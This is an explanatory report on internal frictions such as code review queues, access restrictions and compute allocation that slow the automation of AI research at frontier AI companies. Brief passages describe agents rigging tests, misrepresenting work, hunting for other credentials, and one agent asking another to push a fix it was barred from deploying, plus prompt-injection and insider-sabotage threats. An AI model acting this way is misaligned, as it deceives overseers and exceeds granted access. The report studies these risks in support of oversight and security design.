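# Organizational frictions inside AI companies that slow the automation of AI research

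## What AI companies are automating and why little resistance is expected

AI research and development covers the work of building and improving AI models, from writing training code to choosing and running experiments. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now give a growing part of that work to agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as editing code or launching experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic has published about itself. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

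The companies intend to go further. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of company researchers, officials and forecasters. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Forecasts like this depend on both what future models can do and how readily the companies use the models they already have. Many people expect AI companies to do this faster than anyone else.

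### The steps of a research project

Most AI research relies more on patient adjustment than on sudden insight. Clark describes the usual cycle, in which researchers take a system that works well, scale up some part of it, such as the data or the computing power, see what breaks, find the engineering fix, and scale again. A single project in this cycle has about seven steps. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics.

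The researcher first chooses this question over many others by guessing which idea will be worth the effort. The researcher then writes a program to prepare the new data mix, changes the program that trains the model, and does a good deal of debugging. If the change modifies code that the whole company shares, someone else checks it in a process called code review. Once the reviewer is satisfied, the author can merge the change, or add it to the shared code.

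The researcher then needs computing power, or compute. The same kinds of chips train the company's next model, serve its customers and run its agents, so a team has to obtain a share of the experiment compute, the part set aside for testing research ideas. Running an experiment may only require starting a program, but a large one runs on many machines, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure and sometimes intervene. Afterwards the researcher judges whether the model really improved or whether a bug or a lucky test produced the gain. If the gain looks real, the company decides whether to try the idea at a larger scale and finally whether to include it in a major training run, the computation that produces or updates a model. Such runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, so a bad decision about what to include is expensive.

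Published descriptions of AI research give uneven attention to getting code accepted and getting compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Toner and colleagues divide it by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and allocate compute, while research engineers write and fix code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Neither description lists getting code accepted as a separate step, and only Toner and colleagues mention allocating compute. A list of technical tasks can easily leave out the need for another person's consent at both steps.

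Agents have advanced furthest in engineering, which makes up much of AI research. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball describes an illustrative company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small efficiency gains within known methods and 200 look for new methods. Both groups repeatedly design and run experiments, and much of their work is writing software.

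### Why many expect fast adoption

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the low-resistance argument most plainly. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote the essay in reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect advanced AI to spread slowly through consequential work. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, a lag the two attribute largely to safety concerns, often backed by regulation.

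The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the worry about slow spread is much weaker inside AI companies. It says that regulation there is light, the staff are extremely skilled at using AI, and "no particular obstacle" keeps them from the latest models. The two sides disagree less about AI companies than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the slow spread of AI through the rest of society, and they wrote that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They expect the automation of AI research itself to increase gradually.

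Other writers give further reasons. Toner and colleagues describe a "dual advantage" for researchers at these companies. The researchers know their own models well enough to pick tasks that suit the models, and new models tend to suit AI research because it is the work their builders know best. One company employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than one person could have built. Chan and colleagues add that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that the companies hold unmatched data on how they work.

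Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that no one has more power over the speed of AI research than the company doing it. The company owns the software, knows where its delays are, can record what its researchers do and train models to do the same, and can move people and money without asking anyone outside. It also has a strong motive, because Paleka thinks every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research and development. With so much pressure on this one kind of work, he concludes, it would be odd if easy gains remained. Anyone who believes internal delays are large has to answer that argument. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where the companies dislike the effects.

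All this makes a good case that the companies can automate AI research and want to. But an organisation with thousands of staff may not pursue automation at every step. The company may want agents to do as much as possible, while its security team, its reviewers and the owners of its largest training runs each have sound reasons to restrict them.

### What the law requires

The argument's first premise, that companies need no outside permission, is correct under the three American state laws on the most advanced models. But the law does address what companies do with their models internally.

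California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable they are. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework describing which catastrophic risks they test for and what they do about them. The framework must cover how the company reviews those risks when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule set by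 the company.

AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company does not have to publish a report on a new model until it deploys the model in this sense, so it can use the model for its own research for months beforehand. The law's incident reporting rules do cover internal use. A company must tell the state if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

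New York and Illinois have copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its wording on internal use is nearly identical. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), registration starts in January 2027, and the published framework and yearly independent audit start in January 2028.

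| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must cover internal use | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
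| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Approval before agents do research | None | None | None |

New York's registration requirement comes closest to a licence. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons, but filing it involves no test of the model and no judgement about what agents may do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The Illinois auditor checks after the fact whether a company has complied.

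So in December 2026, "absence of regulation" means that companies don't need prior approval, though they must document and report. Chan and colleagues consider even the reporting requirements inadequate. They write that current mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover internal use for AI research or do not specify what companies should measure.

The laws may slow companies in a less direct way. All three require a company to follow the framework it has written, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company commits in its framework to certain tests before a model goes into wide internal use, it can't lawfully skip them to save a week. It can still change this commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A hospital or law firm that wants to hand licensed work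 to AI can't rewrite the licensing rules itself.

### Frictions and capability limits

The counter-case starts from the fact that work with no outside gatekeeper can still have plenty of gatekeepers inside. Five of them matter most:

- human review of code before it merges;
- restrictions on who and what may touch the systems that train models;
- competition between teams, products and training runs for computing power;
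- company safety rules that a model must satisfy before staff can use it widely;
- researchers' reluctance to leave a costly experiment to an agent.

Each of the five can delay an agent that has done its part of the work well, and all five come under more strain as agents produce more code and propose more experiments. Those who hold this view accept that the companies want to automate, but argue that this is not enough when a company must also protect its models, work with a fixed stock of chips and avoid spoiling training runs.

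A friction is a rule, habit, queue or doubt inside a company that delays or limits the use of AI the company already has, whereas a capability limit is something the AI cannot yet do well. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. This is a capability limit, because no change in company policy would make the model pass. The allocation of compute is a friction. Ball observes in Hyperdimensional that as long as compute is scarce, dividing it among research directions will remain a bureaucratic and ultimately political process. Even an agent with a brilliant and correctly coded experiment would have to wait for its share.

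A delay counts as an organizational friction if it would remain even if the AI could do the task perfectly. This test does not always give a clear answer. Today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so it is sensible for a reviewer to read every line an agent writes. That review becomes a friction to the extent that it continues after the faults are fixed, or covers work in which they don't occur. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a given delay comes from the AI's faults and how much from friction, and people inside the companies may not know either.

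Chan and colleagues use the word "friction" more broadly. They name four that could hold back an acceleration of AI progress: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. These are mostly features of the technology, and a company could not remove them by changing its rules.

### Amdahl's law

How much can a few slow steps matter if agents make everything else much faster? A rule from computer engineering, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives a first answer. Let p be the share of the total work time that a new tool speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds that share up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

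S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents make 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the agents worked instantly, the 20 hours would remain, so the project could never be more than 5 times faster. The work that agents don't speed up becomes the bottleneck, the step that sets the pace of the whole process. In this example, its share of the project's time grows from a fifth to more than two thirds.

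Once agents are fast, a company can gain more by cutting an hour from a review queue than by improving the agents. Making the agents another ten times faster would cut the project from 28 hours to just under 21, while halving the 20 hours they don't speed up would cut it to 18.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the steps that aren't automated take as long as before. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real company. A researcher can start a second project while the first one waits, so waiting slows research less than the formula implies. But agents that produce more code can lengthen the queue for review. If the 20 hours grew to 40, the same tenfold gain would yield an overall speed-up of only about 2.1.

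People also disagree about whether the slow part will stay slow. Toner and colleagues present Amdahl's law as one of several pictures of the future held by workshop participants. In that picture, AI takes over coding and running experiments, but progress is still limited by work such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres. In a rival picture, each gain in speed helps researchers remove the next bottleneck, so the limit on progress keeps rising. Toner and colleagues found that early evidence may not settle the dispute, because one observer may see a lasting bottleneck where another sees a problem that will soon be solved.

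The workshop's version of the law uses examples of things AI cannot yet do, but the same arithmetic applies to things a company does not yet let it do. Both belong to the 1 − p that agents leave untouched. Overcoming a capability limit requires a better model, whereas a company can remove a friction with the models it has, if it is willing to accept the risk that the rule or reviewer was there to prevent.

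## Human review of code

Code review is often the first place where an agent's finished work has to wait for a person. This wait is easier to measure than most internal delays because the software that stores a company's code records when an author proposes a change, when reviewers comment on it and when it merges.

### From an agent's draft to a merge

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new mix of training data. They describe the change to an agent, which edits the program that prepares the data, runs it on a small sample and fixes whatever breaks. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a set of edits with a request to merge them. Automated tests check whether the code still behaves as it should, and when one fails, the agent can repair the change without taking up anyone's time. Other AI models then read the edits and comment on possible mistakes. Finally, a person reads the change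 and either asks for revisions or approves it for merging.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, describes in detail how the company reviews code. Anthropic's agents follow written coding guidelines and check their code for security problems as they write it. When a pull request opens, several review agents read it, each with one narrow task and access to records of past incidents. Anthropic prefers this to a single all-purpose reviewer because separate agents have different blind spots, so one can catch what another misses. Conventional scanning programs post their findings on the same pull request.

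Anthropic sorts its code into tiers by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", which includes some entire codebases. For other code, agents can approve changes. The company logs each of these approvals with the reasoning behind it, and people later check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. Before a new review agent can approve changes, it posts comments that a person must approve, and security staff try to slip malicious changes past it. Clinton does not say which tier holds the code that trains Anthropic's Claude models.

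### What review protects

The most obvious purpose of review is to catch errors. Automated tests only check for problems that someone anticipated, and a faulty training program may finish without crashing but produce a slightly worse model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that such a flaw is expensive to repair once it has reached a trained model, because the company has to train the model again. The company may also never notice the flaw. Agents add errors of their own, such as leaving a task half done or rigging a test so that the work appears to pass.

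Review also protects security. Clinton lists the threats that Anthropic designs its checks against. An attacker might hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, or plant malicious code in an outside software package that the agent treats as safe. Agents also introduce more ordinary vulnerabilities as they write more code. An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Anthropic has an agent that diagnoses outages and is allowed to write a fix but not deploy it. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change.

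The third purpose is shared understanding. Reviewing code teaches engineers what their colleagues have built and enables them to repair it when its author is away. Bodkin and colleagues call review fundamentally "a comprehension activity" and cite earlier research in which reviewers said that understanding the change was their main difficulty.

If agents never made mistakes and nobody could hijack them, reviewers would have little left to catch, but people would still need time to understand what the agents had built. Reviewing code to understand it is therefore the clearest case of a friction.

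### Why queues grow

A simple model from queueing theory shows how a modest rise in output can cause a large rise in waiting. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a day. Changes arrive at random moments and join a single queue, the team takes them in order, and some take longer to review than others. If μ is the number of changes the team can review per day and λ is the number that arrive per day, the mean time W that a change spends waiting and under review, in days, is:

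W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula holds only while arrivals stay below capacity. The table assumes an eight-hour working day.

| Changes arriving per day | Mean time from submission to decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 8 hours | 99 |
| 120 | No stable value | Grows by 20 a day |

If a team can review 100 changes a day, an increase from 80 to 95 arrivals a day quadruples the wait. Changes arrive in bunches, and the team can clear a bunch only with its spare capacity, which falls from 20 changes a day to 5. At 120 arrivals a day, the team has no spare capacity and the backlog grows by 20 changes a day. After 30 working days, 600 changes would be waiting, which is six days' work for the whole team.

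Agents can lengthen the queue by producing more code, but also by writing changes that take longer to read, which reduces the team's capacity. With 80 arrivals a day, a fall in capacity from 100 to 85 has the same effect on waiting as a rise in arrivals to 95. Revisions also add to the load. If reviewers send back one change in five each time they look, 80 new changes a day turn into 80 / (1 − 0.2) = 100 reviews a day, which uses up the team's entire original capacity.

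*Queue & AI* (2026) illustrates the delayed effect with a software team that has just adopted an AI assistant. The first quarterly report shows more code, features and completed tasks. Six months later, review queues are longer, and senior engineers spend more of their time correcting code that had looked fine at first glance.

Unlike the reviewers in the model, real reviewers can hurry. A team with 600 changes waiting will probably start to skim, so overload can lead to less careful review instead of a longer wait. The company can also take work out of the human queue. If automated reviewers handled 40 of the 120 daily changes, people would again review 80, and the mean wait would return to 24 minutes.

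### Anthropic's bottleneck

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that as staff pushed more code around the organisation, "human code review has become a new bottleneck", and presented this as a case of Amdahl's law. Clinton similarly writes that once most developers were running several agents at a time, it became obvious that the team could move only as fast as people could review code. Neither source gives a figure for how long code waits for review.

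Anthropic responded by automating much of its code review. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested this retrospectively on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

This result is useful because all of these bugs had got past whatever checks were in place at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. The test is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer would work on code that trains models, where a bug may never cause a visible incident. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms engineers would have had to read.

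Anthropic now requires its review agents to write a proof that a finding is valid, evidently because false alarms were a concern. Clinton reports that as confidence in the findings grew, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The company has also been willing to pay for thorough review. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, one Anthropic team plotted the number of review agents and the depth of their reading against the bugs they found, and chose the most intensive version. Anthropic also sells a multi-agent reviewer to other companies, and ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* describes its aim as "depth, not speed".

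### What happened at ordinary companies

The best measurements of the review bottleneck come from outside the AI industry. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish's records cover code, tasks, calendars and the use of three AI coding tools, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

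The study used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change at companies that adopted agents and subtracts the change over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. If output rose from 100 to 150 at the adopters and from 100 to 110 at the others, the design would attribute an increase of 40 to the agents. A plain before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because software companies changed in many other ways over the same years. Companies adopted agents at different times, so each could serve as a comparison until it adopted them.

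The method works only if the companies that adopted agents would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because when each company adopted agents depended heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which had little to do with how fast it was growing. A company that bought agents because it expected a busy year would still distort the result.

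The paper measured finished work mainly by counting resolved issues, which are tasks in a tracking program that close once the code is in use. Its revision of 14 November 2026 gives noticeably different figures from the 4 August version. The software writer Chris Woodruff (2026) sets out the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
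|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Recorded work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, and at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline significance |

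The August figures suggested that agents had produced more code but no clear increase in finished work. The November figures suggest that some of the extra code did become finished work, and the new estimate of 13.7% is above the earlier version's upper limit of 12%. The later data include five more months, in which agents improved and companies had time to adjust, but the set of companies also changed, and either could explain the difference. Finished work grew much less than code in both versions, and less than a third as much in the November figures.

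Review appears to be the reason. After a company adopted agents, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. As in the queueing model, more changes arrived and each one took more effort. Although 79.1% of the companies had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

A company cannot easily increase its review capacity by hiring. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if companies had assigned reviewers at random. Capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the system, and a new employee understands none of it at first. The companies did move existing staff from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%.

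The slower reviews seem to have maintained quality, since bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This surprised Woodruff, who had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of new code by approving it without much thought. He withdrew the claim but cautioned that companies that pay for a service like Jellyfish may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages.

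Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the years to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to about 2.8 times its level in the slow case. A five-year projection depends heavily on its assumptions, but it gives an idea of how much a company might gain by speeding up review. Woodruff worries that such numbers will lead managers to make review merely look faster, for instance by letting more changes through automatically.

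Other studies also find that when developers use AI, the amount of code they write rises more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. By the time developers were using autonomous agents, AI tools had raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, while their organisations delivered software no faster. Those figures compare heavy users with other teams, so they can't show that AI caused the difference.

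Engineers give a similar account. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% of whom said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The survey's sponsor sells AI review tools, so it had an interest in that answer. The sponsor's chief executive told Kerner that when engineers' time was expensive, product managers weeded out weak ideas before anyone wrote code. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, the executive said, reviewers have to weed out weak ideas too.

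### How far this applies to AI companies

Review is likely to slow AI companies less than the companies in Chen and Stratton's data. Their staff know the models well, and Anthropic has AI do far more of its code review than those companies did. Much research code may also never need review. Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude writes at least 90% of the company's code if scripts and experimental code are included, and the company counts this separately from the code it merges. A script used for only one experiment doesn't need to enter the shared codebase. Even when a change does need review, the wait doesn't delay the experiment if it would have spent the same hours waiting for chips.

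Other differences point the opposite way. A mistake in shared training code can ruin far more valuable work than a faulty feature in an office program can. The volume of code has also grown much faster. Chen and Stratton found a 44% rise in lines of code, while Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the number of changes grew in proportion, the team in the queueing example would go from 80 changes a day to 115 with the 44% rise, a little more than it could handle, and to 640 with the eightfold rise. Anthropic itself warns that lines of code are a crude measure.

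An ordinary company facing 115 changes can move some staff from writing to reviewing and accept a longer wait, but these adjustments would not be enough for 640. An AI company would have to change its method of review long before its queue reached that length, so the percentages from ordinary companies are a poor guide to the delay it would face. The finding about familiarity probably does apply to AI companies, because a large training system has many parts that only a few people know well.

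### Companies that stop reading

Those who doubt that review will slow AI research much can argue that AI companies are giving up line-by-line human reading of code. Bodkin and colleagues collect several statements that support this. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, said that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced. roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps in which people gradually stop checking individual pieces of work and intervene only when something goes wrong. He says Anthropic is on the third step and moving towards the fourth.

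These are individuals' impressions, and neither company has said it has stopped reading its training code. But they fit Clinton's description of Anthropic, where an internal version of a Claude product merges more than half of all code. Clinton also writes that human engineers own "final approval" and that human accountability remains central. For code that agents approve, this must mean that a person is accountable for the change, whether or not anyone has read it.

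Some evidence suggests that a company can make this shift without obvious damage. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. The drop in downtime is reassuring for software whose failures show up quickly, but it is weaker evidence for research code, where a subtle error might look like an experimental result.

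Bodkin and colleagues studied public code for signs that people at AI developers were reading changes less closely. They examined pull requests in more than 2,100 open-source projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Among changes in which they found no trace of AI, the share that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. Review declined most clearly at 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes. Their share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

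The drop in comments per line was much more widespread. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more. This estimate is rough because the comment and code figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give.

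Other explanations are more innocent. Automated reviewers may have dealt with small points before a person looked at the code, and agents may write long routine passages that need no comment. Public code also differs from a company's private code, and Bodkin and colleagues note that contributors to public projects have reasons to hide their use of AI.

At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, comments per change rose by more than a third while the average change grew by only about 6%, so reviewers were commenting more on each line. Ordinary companies seem to have kept up their standard of review and accepted the delay. In the AI developers' public projects, people still reviewed changes but gave each line less attention. If the same has happened with the developers' private code, an outsider could learn very little from a short review queue at an AI company about how well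 anyone had checked the code.

### Approval without understanding

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless", and they apply this to the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads. A person supervises that work, corrects the agent's course and approves the result, but can do all of this without understanding what the agent did. Kerner reports a survey that points to the same problem in ordinary companies. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written.

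Understanding of the code may also be hard to recover later. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well afterwards and, on average, worked little or no faster. A company that stops reading its code could have fewer people able to read it when something goes wrong.

"Meaningless" seems too strong a word to describe all that approval does. Automated reviewers can partly protect correctness and security, and a company can measure how well they do it by planting faults for them to find. But bug counts don't measure whether anyone at the company could still explain how its training code works. Bodkin and colleagues found no AI company that publishes a measure of this.

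The proposed comprehension audit tests people rather than code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work that has changed the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or the conclusion of an experiment, which may span hundreds of pull requests. The auditor studies the code and records, then calls in the people responsible at short notice, so they have no time to cram, and questions them much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.

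Between them, the contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process that led to it, but they need only be familiar with the results. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If they fall short, the company must withhold every system that depends on the work, even from internal use, until they meet this standard. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

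The audits rely on sampling. If a share f of all the company's work would fail, and the auditor picks n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and if one piece in twenty fails, the same chance takes 90 audits. For a given failure rate, the number of audits doesn't depend on the total volume of work, so it need not rise as agents produce more code, whereas the effort of reading every change does.

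Sampling can reveal that a company is losing control of its own code, but it will miss most individual mistakes, so the company would still need another form of review to catch them. No company has yet tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature, that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be lenient, and that competition could push companies to weaken the process. A company that adopted the audits in full would also deliberately add friction, because a failed audit could stop work that had passed every automated check.

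## Limits on who and what may touch training systems

Merged training code has no effect until it runs, and running it requires access to some of an AI company's most closely guarded systems. An agent that has written a correct program may still lack permission to start it, read the data it needs, or look at the machines it runs on.

### What companies guard, and against whom

AI companies guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. They also guard their training code, their clusters (large groups of linked machines that train models), credentials for other systems, and research secrets, such as a data mix that worked well.

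Model weights and research secrets need different defences. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-a-second connection. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A cap doesn't protect a research secret that fits in a sentence, so the company has to limit how many people and agents have access to it.

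Security teams have long planned for outside thieves and for insiders who misuse their legitimate access. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what its developer intended, is a new kind of insider. Companies give agents permissions much like those of employees, so such an agent could interfere with the training of later models or sabotage the tests meant to expose it.

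Agents can also do damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and a third tried to change a live database.

### The main restrictions

Companies usually start from the rule that people and programs should have access only to what their tasks require. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company applied this rule to its coding agent, Codex. The agent could edit files only in approved folders, and administrators set limits that users could not override. The rule causes delay when a task changes partway through. A researcher comparing two training runs may find that the difference comes from another team's dataset and have to request access before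 continuing.

A company can require a second person's approval for the most sensitive actions, such as copying weights. The approval may take only a minute, but a request sent at 7 p.m. waits 14 hours if the approver starts work at 9 a.m.

Compartments hide a project from colleagues who don't work on it. The delay they cause is hard to see, because researchers can't ask for a result they don't know exists, and two teams may repeat the same failed experiment. An agent that could search all of a company's code and messages might leak secrets between projects, so the company has to confine it to the projects its user may see, which keeps it from using most of what the company has learned.

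Companies also run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from affecting other systems. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. OpenAI also limited Codex's network traffic, allowing expected destinations, blocking others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's web lookups returned OpenAI's stored copies of pages. An agent that needs a software package released that morning may therefore have to wait for someone to approve the download.

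### Why agents meet these limits more often

An employee collects permissions over months or years and learns whom to ask for more, while an agent starts each task with whatever permissions its settings allow. Agents are often most useful when they combine information from many places, such as code, cluster logs, training data and notes from earlier experiments. But the systems that hold this information may each check permissions separately.

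Agents also work at night and in large numbers. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. By November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the figure was 5.7. If each agent needed a person's permission just once a day, staff would soon have more requests than they could consider carefully.

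Companies must also decide whose permissions an agent should have. If it acts under its user's identity, it can reach everything the user can, including systems that have nothing to do with the task. If it has its own identity with narrower permissions, it lacks access that the user takes for granted. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in to a system partway through a task and began looking for other credentials instead of asking for help.

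### Debugging a crashed training job

Suppose a training job on 64 machines crashes at 2 a.m. because one machine has run out of memory. A recent change made each machine load twice as much data at once. The researcher is asleep and won't start work until 8 a.m.

An AI agent without access to the cluster can read the training code but not the records of what happened on the machines. Suppose a training job fails, and at 8:00 a researcher pastes the error message into a conversation with the agent. The agent asks for the log of the machine that failed first, then its memory use, and then the settings of the last successful job. If each exchange takes 20 minutes, the agent finds the cause at 9:00, and the researcher restarts the job at 9:10.

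With read-only access to the cluster, the agent collects the same information itself. It finds the cause at 2:20 and prepares a fix, which the researcher checks in the morning. If the agent is also allowed to restart this one job, training resumes at 2:30.

| Agent's access to the cluster | Finds the cause | Job restarts | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9:00 | 9:10 | 7 hours 10 minutes |
| Read only | 2:20 | 8:10 | 6 hours 10 minutes |
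| Read, and restart this job | 2:20 | 2:30 | 30 minutes |

At night, read access saves an hour, and permission to restart saves another 5 hours and 40 minutes. If the job had crashed at 10 a.m. with the researcher at their desk, read access would have saved 40 minutes and permission to restart would have saved almost nothing. Restrictions on changing a cluster therefore matter most when agents work unattended.

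Companies can grant read access with less risk. OpenAI's published example rules let Codex inspect jobs on a cluster and read their logs without asking. Agents seem good at this work. According to OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help.

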